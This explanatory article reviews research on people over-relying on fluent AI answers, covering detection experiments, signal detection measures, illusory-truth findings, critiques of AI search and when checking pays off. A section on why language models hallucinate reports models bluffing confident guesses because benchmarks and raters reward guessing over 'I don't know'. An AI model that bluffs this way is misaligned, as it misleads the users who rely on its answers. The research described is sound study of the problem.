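# Over-reliance on fluent AI answers and the errors users miss

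## How experiments measure whether people notice a wrong answer

Over-reliance on AI answers means accepting a wrong answer from a chatbot or AI search tool, whether or not the answer cites sources. The language models behind these tools write fluently even when the content is wrong. Some of what they write is hallucination, meaning plausible statements that are false or that their sources don't support. Psychologists and computer scientists run controlled experiments to find out how often users accept such errors and what helps users notice them.

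Many of the errors are mundane. In September 2026 a woman in Kodiak, Alaska, searched Google for "Alaska snipe season" (a snipe is a small shorebird). The AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results, gave September 1 as the opening date, which is correct for some regions of Alaska but not for Kodiak. She shot three birds, learned that the state's general waterfowl season opens on October 8, and reported herself. *Woman Calls Police on Herself After Google's AI Overviews Led Her to Poach* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the wildlife officer ran a similar search and got similar results, though he also wrote that more research would have led her to the right dates. The state still cited her. *Misleading Google AI instructions cause Kodiak woman to be cited for illegal snipe hunt* (Brooks, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the Alaska Department of Public Safety who expects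 "more of this type of thing in the future".

Other states have had similar trouble. In October, Runberg (2026) reported in *Minnesota DNR cautions hunters, anglers to avoid AI for researching season info* that some Minnesota hunters admitted to checking zones and season dates with AI instead of the regulations. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* describes AI search results that presented failed bills as current law.

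The sentence "snipe season begins on September 1" doesn't look wrong, so a reader who doesn't know that the date varies by region can find the error only through verification, which means consulting a source other than the answer itself. News reports show that people sometimes skip this step, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because people don't report correct answers to newspapers, or errors they never discover. To measure the rate, someone has to know in advance which answers are wrong.

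### What the user sees

A link-based search engine returns a ranked list of web pages, and the user chooses which to read and which to believe. An AI Overview puts one prose answer above that list, with links to its sources embedded in the text. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in the spring of 2026. They got an Overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Users do not ask for these summaries, and Xu and colleagues think many may not realize a machine wrote them.

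With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user chooses to consult the AI and can ask follow-up questions. Some chatbots search the web before replying and attach links, while others answer from what the model learned in training.

The format affects what an experimenter can count. An AI answer usually makes one main claim that a person can accept or reject. A page of links may hold several claims that contradict each other, and the person has to assemble an answer from them.

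### The standard experiment

Experimenters start with questions whose answers they know. A good question is one that most participants can't answer from memory but anyone can look up. For example, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, which is Colombia. Correct answers can change over time. The same experiment included a question about which country has the most forest per person, and the answer changed from Suriname to Guyana after the data were collected.

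Researchers can get the wrong answers in two ways. One is to pick questions that the model tends to get wrong. The errors are then real, but such questions become harder to find as models improve. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from Search Arena, a public collection in which people compare answers from two AI search tools. They wanted only questions where people had marked both answers as bad, but current models answered most of these correctly. They kept one and wrote five themselves, aiming for topics where sources conflict or where a source fits only part of the question.

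The other way is to use planted errors, which are wrong answers that the experimenters insert on purpose. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a model extract facts from three articles about wildlife conservation and found that all fifteen of its answers were accurate. So they ran the model again and told it to give "plausible but incorrect answers". For an article about a project in Scotland, the planted location was Alberta, Canada. One of the researchers then edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail, since participants might otherwise have identified them by their appearance.

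Planting errors makes an experiment somewhat less realistic, because an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes unprompted, but it lets the experimenters control how many errors there are. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, and 30% in the one by Irons and colleagues. By comparison, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the individual claims in AI Overviews, though an unsupported claim may still be true.

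Researchers then randomly assign each person a version of the tool, so that the groups should start out about equally knowledgeable and equally suspicious. Often they also choose at random which questions come with a wrong answer, so a high acceptance rate for wrong answers cannot come from those answers happening to fall on the hardest questions. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, for example, some participants saw the chatbot name Colombia and others saw it name Venezuela.

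Then the participants work through the questions while the experimenters record what they do:

- Acceptance. Irons and colleagues had people mark each answer with a tick or a cross. Yazan and colleagues gave four options and noted whether the person chose the one the chatbot had suggested.
- Checking. Earlier experiments often just asked people whether they had looked anything up. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited, which also separates a visit to another AI tool from a visit to an ordinary website.
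- Confidence. After each judgment the person rates how sure they are, for instance from 1 to 10. Researchers can then assess calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the judgment turns out right.

Participants must also have read an answer before they can accept it. Yazan and colleagues kept the button to the next page inactive for ten seconds and then asked which option the chatbot had given. They excluded people who failed this check on more than half of the questions.

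The response options also affect what an experiment measures. When participants can only mark an answer with a tick or a cross, anyone who rejects a wrong answer has judged it correctly. When they choose among four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, may still choose another wrong country. Yazan and colleagues therefore analyzed agreement and accuracy separately, since that person did not over-rely on the chatbot but still answered incorrectly. Some experiments also offer "I don't know". Choosing it when one could have given an answer is called suspending judgment. Researchers need to count these responses separately because the person has avoided the error without identifying it.

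### What the AI group is up against

An experiment also needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison decides which question the experiment can answer.

To learn whether AI answers lead to more mistakes than ordinary search, researchers give one group an AI tool and another a link-based search engine. Yazan and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Spatharioti and colleagues did this with consumer product research. This comparison is the closest match to a choice users really face, but the groups differ in the form of the material, its content and the effort it takes, so the comparison can't show which difference caused a result. The link group also has no single answer to accept or reject, so researchers usually compare the share of final answers that are right.

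A group with no AI help shows what people would have believed anyway. Suppose 40% of unaided people answer "Venezuela" to the plant question, and 45% do so after a chatbot suggests it. All of the 45% count as over-reliant because they accepted a wrong answer, but the chatbot seems to have changed the outcome for only about 5 people in 100. Kim and colleagues included a group without AI in an experiment on medical questions.

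Experiments that compare one AI design with another keep the most conditions the same, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to one feature. Irons and colleagues showed every group AI answers to the same items and varied only the material for checking them: the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by an AI. Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and friendly phrases. They made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. These experiments don't show whether either design is better or worse than a page of links.

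### Misses, false alarms and trust

Over-reliance can be measured by the miss rate, which is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the person rejects. Under-reliance is rejecting a right answer as wrong. Each such rejection is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers rejected.

These rates have different denominators, which is why a single accuracy score can mislead. Irons and colleagues found that overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in their three groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI was right 70% of the time, but one group accepted 65% of its answers and another accepted 87%. The group that accepted the most also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy alone would have made the three designs seem about equally safe.

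Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, but a high rating does not by itself show over-reliance, which is a behavior rather than an attitude. In the data of Irons and colleagues, trust in the AI correlated with acceptance of its answers at 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. Trust in the checking material did not correlate with acceptance, and people rated the three kinds of material about equally but behaved very differently with them.

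Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with acceptance, they would not show whether people notice wrong answers, because acceptance is a mistake only when the answer is wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out in the pooled data, where trust had no detectable relation to accuracy. Both experiments also asked about trust after the task. Irons and colleagues note that by then, a person who had accepted nearly everything might have concluded that the AI must be good.

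### One hundred answers

A user can miss most of the wrong answers and still judge most answers correctly. Suppose a user reads 100 AI answers, of which 10 are wrong, and accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 3 of the 90 right ones. The miss rate is 80%, but 89 of the 100 judgments are correct, because the user rejected 2 wrong answers and accepted 87 right ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have made 90 correct judgments.

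If 30 of the 100 answers are wrong and the user's habits stay the same, an 80% miss rate means the user accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers. A false-alarm rate of about 3% means the user rejects roughly 2 of the 70 right answers.

| | 10 wrong answers in 100 | 30 wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 3 | 2 |
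| Right answers accepted | 87 | 68 |
| Miss rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 3% |
| Correct judgments | 89% | 74% |
| Correct judgments if the user accepts everything | 90% | 70% |

The accuracy score has dropped by 15 points, although the user is as good at spotting errors as before. The user was one point less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, and is now four points more accurate. At these rates, checking produces more correct judgments than accepting everything only if more than one answer in seven is wrong.

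An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the share of answers that were wrong, because two experiments that planted different shares can report different accuracies for people who behave identically. The miss rate, which is the fraction of wrong answers that users accept, does not depend on that share. But a user could bring it down to zero by rejecting every answer, so experiments also need to report the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of correct answers that users reject.

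### Unable to tell, or unwilling to reject

A user who misses 80% of wrong answers may see no difference between them and right ones, or may find them somewhat doubtful but need a lot of doubt before rejecting any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, can distinguish these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) applied it to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

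The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some doubt. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but some right answers cause more doubt than some wrong ones. Doubt about right answers and doubt about wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reader rejects an answer when the doubt passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. It is zero when the reader leans neither way, positive when they are reluctant to reject an answer, and negative when they reject readily. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these measures on AI models that check other models' work. They point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a checker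 that rejects more is not necessarily better and may only be more suspicious.

Both numbers follow from the detection rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For the user with 10 wrong answers in 100, $H$ is 2/10 and $F$ is 3/90. Their $z$ values are −0.84 and −1.83, which give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 1.3.

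A sensitivity of 1.0 means this user has a modest but real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each side by side and told to pick the wrong one, the user would succeed about 76% of the time. The 80% miss rate is mostly due to the threshold. If the same user moved it to the neutral point, the miss rate would fall to about 31%, but the user would then reject about 28 of the 90 right answers along with 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

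By contrast, a user who rejects one answer in five at random also catches 2 of the 10 wrong answers, and so has the same 80% miss rate, but rejects 18 right answers as well. This user's sensitivity is zero. Urging them to be more careful would not help, because they would still reject right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

This distinction matters when evaluating a proposed remedy. If a warning label raises caught errors from 2 in 10 to 7 in 10 and false alarms rise from 3 to 28, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If false alarms instead stay at 3, people have become much better at telling them apart, and sensitivity has risen to about 2.4. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only the caught errors. Chen and colleagues note that decades of research on human operators, including work on automation bias (the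 tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself), found that decision aids can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

Low sensitivity may not be the reader's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, lists poor interface design and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss relevant cues, along with lapses in attention, motivation and training.

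A high criterion is not always a fault, either. If all mistakes are equally serious, the criterion that produces the most correct judgments is $\ln[(1-p)/p]\,/\,d'$, where $p$ is the share of wrong answers. With a sensitivity of 1.0, this is about 2.2 when 10 answers in 100 are wrong and about 0.8 when 30 are. The user's criterion of 1.3 is therefore a little too low in the first case, where accepting every answer would give one more correct judgment per 100, and too high in the second, where accepting every answer would give fewer correct judgments than the user makes. The best criterion also changes when some mistakes are more serious than others.

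In practice, these estimates are rough. Yazan and colleagues showed each participant three wrong answers, so one person's miss rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Researchers therefore pool data from many people, or fit statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% are also a problem because their $z$ values are infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of answers before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It changes almost nothing for the user with 10 wrong answers, but with three wrong answers per person it raises a detection rate of 0% to 12.5%.

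## The view that a fluent single answer hides its errors

One explanation for over-reliance is that the form of an AI answer hides its errors. The answer reads smoothly, comes in a single voice and seldom expresses doubt, whether it is right or wrong. On this view, a reader can miss an error without being lazy or gullible, because nothing on the screen points to it. The argument draws on work by psychologists who study how people judge trivia, critics of AI search, and researchers who study why language models guess.

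### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. It is a reasonable clue to truth, since a statement that fits what you already know is easier to take in than one that clashes with it. But a statement can also be easy to read because the font is clear or because you saw it last week, and people are bad at telling why a statement was easy to read.

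In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate their confidence that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. One false statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while belief in the others did not change.

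Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

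Repeated statements seem truer, and this is usually explained by repetition making them easier to process and people mistaking the ease for evidence. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by varying the ease without any repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder statements true at chance level and the easier ones true more often. The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

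Smooth prose could do the same, and a language model writes a wrong opening date for the snipe season as smoothly as the right one. But this would explain only part of over-reliance. Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in true and false statements by amounts that did not differ significantly. In signal detection terms, that looks like a shift in the criterion, where people accept more statements of both kinds but get no worse at telling true from false. Critics who say the form of an AI answer makes errors harder to see also have to show that the form removes information.

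### What a list of links shows

Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made that argument in *Situating Search* (2022), months before ChatGPT came out. The paper responded to proposals from Google for language models that would answer questions as an expert would. Bender also objected to the goal itself, telling MIT Technology Review (2022) that it was "infantilizing" to think of getting information as having an expert hand it over.

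One example is a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. In a list of links, the tenant can see that these are different groups and start to work out which to trust. A language model might blend text from several of them into one answer, which hides the range of options and the source of each piece of advice.

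Publishers' names also help readers judge individual claims. In *Information is Relational* (2024), Bender describes a medical search that returns the Mayo Clinic, WebMD, the site of the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patient forum. Many readers already trust some of these sources more than others, but they can't use that judgment if a chatbot merges all four. Bender also recounts that when Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, one Overview advised people to eat a small rock each day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Readers who see that advice on *The Onion*'s own site can tell from the newspaper's name that it is a joke.

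People noticed the rock advice anyway because it was absurd, but a plausible error is harder to notice when its source is missing. A list of links for the Alaska snipe season might have shown different dates for two regions, which would have given users a reason to read further.

The links that many AI tools now attach to their answers may not restore the lost cues. Bender (2024) argues in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* that the summary discourages people from opening the linked pages. Shah and Bender had also warned that a linked page might not contain what the answer says, and Xu and colleagues later found this to be true of some claims in AI Overviews. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people that give some support to Bender's argument. Participants said they gained shallower knowledge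 from AI summaries than from web search, even when the summaries included live links. But these responses reflect how much people felt they had learned, and don't directly measure how many errors they missed.

Some of Bender's technical claims have not held up. The 2024 newsletter says that when a language model gives a correct answer, "this is just by chance". That is hard to reconcile with the trouble Yazan and colleagues had finding questions that current models get wrong. The argument about missing cues still holds, because it applies to any system that merges its sources, however accurate.

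This view is weakened by the possibility that people ignore the cues even when they have them. Shah and Bender (2024) acknowledge in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* that search engines also hide things, since users may not know why the engine returned these pages or ranked them in this order. Both papers argue from examples and earlier research and do not measure how many errors users catch. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared AI search with a search engine. They found that users of AI search decided about as accurately as search engine users when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

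### An answer to your own question

A chatbot's answer looks like a turn in a conversation, whereas a web page is addressed to whoever reads it. People bring expectations to conversations, and the philosopher Paul Grice described these expectations as maxims. Speakers should not assert what they lack evidence for, and they should say as much as the listener needs. Listeners assume speakers follow these rules, so they draw conclusions from what speakers leave out. If you ask a game warden when snipe season opens and the warden says "September 1", you conclude that the warden knows the date and that it applies where you are.

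Shah and Bender's best example of this is someone who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that each nurse line serves only the patients of a particular hospital or insurance plan. A librarian would ask which plan the person has. A page of links would show the names of different providers, giving the person at least a chance to notice that the provider matters. A chatbot would likely give one number. The number may be real, but the answer is wrong to leave out the condition, because the reader then assumes there is none. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender recalls waiting on hold with a friend for a long time before reaching a nurse who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong plan.

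Answering a question also means accepting its assumptions. In 2021 Google answered the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", a language that about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argue that Google should have challenged the question. They also borrow a more dangerous example, in which someone on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asks how many drinks they can have that evening. Answering with any number above zero implies that some drinking is safe.

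The critics doubt that users reliably suspend these expectations just because they know they are talking to a machine, since interpreting language is largely automatic. Shah and Bender cite earlier research in which people trusted systems more when the systems sounded conversational.

### Why a confident tone says little about knowledge

People who are unsure often show it with a pause or an "I think". Language models often don't, which deprives readers of a useful cue when they have already lost the others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

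The first cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it has barely seen them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

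Companies then train the model further, and could teach it to say "I don't know". But they judge models largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, a guess scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

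Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, Model A responds "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 10 right and 20 wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers ranks Model B higher, by 80 points to 70, even though Model A gave no wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in September 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

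They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. Model A keeps its 70 points and Model B falls to 60.

Companies also train models on people's ratings of answers, which pushes the models toward sounding confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A bluff may even look better informed than an honest answer, since "September 30" sounds more knowledgeable than "sometime in autumn". Yet *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false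 questions, so a model can have usable information about how reliable its answer is that never reaches the reader.

This explains why a confident tone can be a poor guide to accuracy, but not how poor. A company can train a model not to bluff even if benchmarks reward bluffing, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several training methods reduce hallucination. Web search also reduces it, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

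### Do the fluency experiments apply to AI answers?

The main objection is that psychologists measured fluency effects on short, isolated statements about which participants knew little and had nothing else to go on. An AI answer is longer, the user has a purpose in asking, and other clues may be available. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect varies a great deal with such conditions:

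| Condition | Effect of repetition on truth ratings (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 |
| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 |
| A cue that the statement is false | −0.18 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies, but the pattern is fairly clear. When people had judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it, the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no effect when people focused on accuracy. When a cue indicated that a statement was false, repetition made people believe it less.

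Another problem is that most of this research is about repetition, while people usually read an AI answer once. The experiments with colored text are a closer match, but their results are less reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true any more often. Fluency may not even cause the repetition effect. *Judging fast and slow* reports that time pressure does not enlarge the effect, although it should if people fell back on a quick feeling of ease. Its findings fit a rival theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory and so makes a statement seem more coherent. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements more is sensible when sources are usually right.

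Those who blame the form of the answer can reply that fluency effects shrink when readers have better cues, which a single AI answer lacks. In the same meta-analysis, the effect reversed when readers were told that a source was unreliable (−0.73) and when statements included wording such as "it is unlikely that" (−0.57), though the second figure rests on only seven measurements. Merging sources into one answer removes the first kind of cue, and rewarding models for guessing discourages the second. A general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference, so knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to counter the effect.

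They can also question whether users judge truth at all. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date wants the date, and may read the answer more like the passive readers than like the people who rated each statement. If so, experiments that have people mark every answer with a tick or a cross may underestimate how many errors users miss in ordinary use. Users have more reason to care about accuracy than people rating trivia, but Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the illusory truth effect persists even when researchers pay people to be accurate.

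Those who give this reply concede that ease of reading is a weak influence by itself, and they attribute most of the effect to the missing cues. That makes the view easier to test. If it is right, showing readers the source of each claim and the model's confidence in it should help them reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

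## The view that accepting AI answers unchecked is usually reasonable

A reader may also miss an error because they had no good reason to look for one. Most AI answers are right, checking takes time, and a wrong answer to most questions does little harm. If all of that holds, someone who checks every answer spends more time checking than the errors would have wasted. People already accept other sources without checking them. For example, few people look up a word in two dictionaries.

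On this view, the experiments described earlier can make a sensible habit look careless because they set the AI's error rate at 30% or 50%. Accepting every answer works badly at those rates, but it could still work well at the rates people normally encounter.

### How often AI answers are wrong

The best-known figures come from the AI startup Oumi, which tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches in two rounds, in October 2025 and February 2026. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

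The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. One asked which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The Overview named the Neuse, but the correct answer is the Little River. Another asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, and the Overview's answer was off by a year.

Such questions are harder than most Google searches, because SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a screening round. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions don't reflect real searches and that some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a fact-checked version that Google made, which addresses the wrong answers but not the unusual questions. On the other hand, Oumi scored only the answer to the question asked, so an Overview could be marked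 right and still contain a false detail elsewhere.

AI answers seem to be more accurate on real searches. Xu and colleagues audited trending searches and found that a cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims in Overviews, which is about a quarter of the claims they counted as unsupported. A typical Overview makes about twelve claims, so the share of Overviews with at least one contradicted claim must be higher. Two-thirds of the searches were about sports or entertainment, and neither audit checked a representative sample of everyday searches against the truth. The error rate for an everyday question is probably below 9%, but we can only guess how far below.

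Ordinary web pages contain errors too. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether users would have done better with the usual search results. The Overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page for the museum's opening year. These sources disagreed, and a user who checked might have opened any of them.

### How often people look further

In ordinary use, people rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to have it recorded. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a cited source on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary (26% of visits, compared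 with 16%).

Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and for questions, so people may behave differently on pages with summaries even if the summaries themselves have no effect. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the Pew data and found that the differences remained after controlling for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits.

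A newer experiment gives firmer evidence that the summaries make people less likely to click outside links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had participants install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. When Google produced an Overview, people who could see it clicked no outside link in 72% of searches, compared with 54% for people whose extension hid it. On searches without an Overview, the two groups behaved alike. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

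These figures show that people seldom go on to read a source, but they don't show that people check too little. More than half of the searches ended without a click even when there was no AI answer. Some of those users gave up, and others found what they wanted on the results page, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to search rankings that made a click-based measure worse while predicted good abandonment improved. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, since a user can compare an Overview with the text under the links without opening any of them, and a user who clicks may just want to read more.

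One result seems to count against the view that people skip checks to save effort. Participants who no longer saw Overviews reported being as satisfied with their searches as everyone else and finding information just as easily. If the AI answers had saved them much work, they would probably have noticed the loss. However, a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search, and it would not detect errors that people never discovered.

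### When a check is worth its cost

Whether people check too little depends on what a check costs and what it prevents. Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $C$ the cost of checking. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked loses $qL$ on average. Someone who checks pays $C$ and still loses $q(1-s)L$, because some errors get through. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

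$$q \times s \times L > C.$$

The loss from an error and the time spent checking can both be measured in minutes. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's second round, and a two-minute check catches 70% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if an uncaught error would lose the user more than $2/(0.09 \times 0.7)$, or about 32 minutes. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to about 286 minutes, or nearly five hours.

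| Chance that the answer is wrong | Loss above which a two-minute check pays | Loss above which a half-minute check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 9% | 32 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3% | 95 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 286 minutes | 71 minutes |

Most idle questions fall well below these thresholds. Someone who wonders when the Bob Marley Museum opened loses nothing if the answer is a year off. A hunter who shoots birds out of season risks a citation, which could easily be worse than losing half an hour. At a 9% error rate, two minutes of checking the state's regulations would be worthwhile.

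The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check flags a right answer and the person looks for another. If a check flags 3% of right answers and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, the threshold rises from 32 minutes to about 36.

It also treats a check as a single step of fixed length, although people can look for as long as they like. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still unfound falls exponentially with time. In one example, a person needs five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft. Fixing an error they find takes ten minutes, and missing one loses them ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At a 9% error rate, the best length for a check is about 12 minutes.

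A person can thus skip checks without being lazy or biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar rule for employees who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In the model, the value of a check is the AI's error rate, multiplied by the chance that the check catches an error and by what the employee gains from redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. Employees who calculate this correctly still leave some errors in.

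Accepting an unchecked answer may be reasonable for the person who decides, but someone else may bear the consequences. In the worked example of Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer. Because the employee counts only their own gains and losses, they can be right to skip a check that the employer would want. AI can then lower the quality of the work even when everyone behaves rationally. The same applies to a student who passes a wrong date on to a study group.

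People may also underestimate a loss because it is distant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about programmers who skim AI-written code, and calls shallow review rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. That is too generous, because whether skimming is rational depends on the expected loss, not on how large the loss feels. A programmer who skims because the damage seems distant has misjudged the loss, even if skimming follows sensibly from that misjudgment.

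### The error rate for this question

The most serious objection is that the user can't see $q$, the chance that this particular answer is wrong, and an average is a poor substitute if errors cluster. Suppose that 90 of 100 questions are easy and the AI gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10 are hard and it gets 81% of them wrong. The average error rate is 9%, which gives the 32-minute threshold. But the right threshold is 286 minutes for the easy questions and about 3.5 minutes for the hard ones. If an error on a hard question would waste 20 minutes, a user who goes by the average will skip the check, although a two-minute check would have prevented an average loss of 11 minutes.

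Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 realistic health questions to Google in September 2026 and had an AI model grade the AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians. Of the Overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, however, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim.

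The 22.2% covers only health questions where physicians expected a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for health questions in general. At that rate, though, a two-minute check would be worthwhile if an error would set the user back more than 13 minutes, and a harmful medical mistake usually does far more damage than that. A patient without medical training can't tell which questions are of this kind. Checking whether an Overview has citations doesn't help either, because Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews without any scored about as well as the rest.

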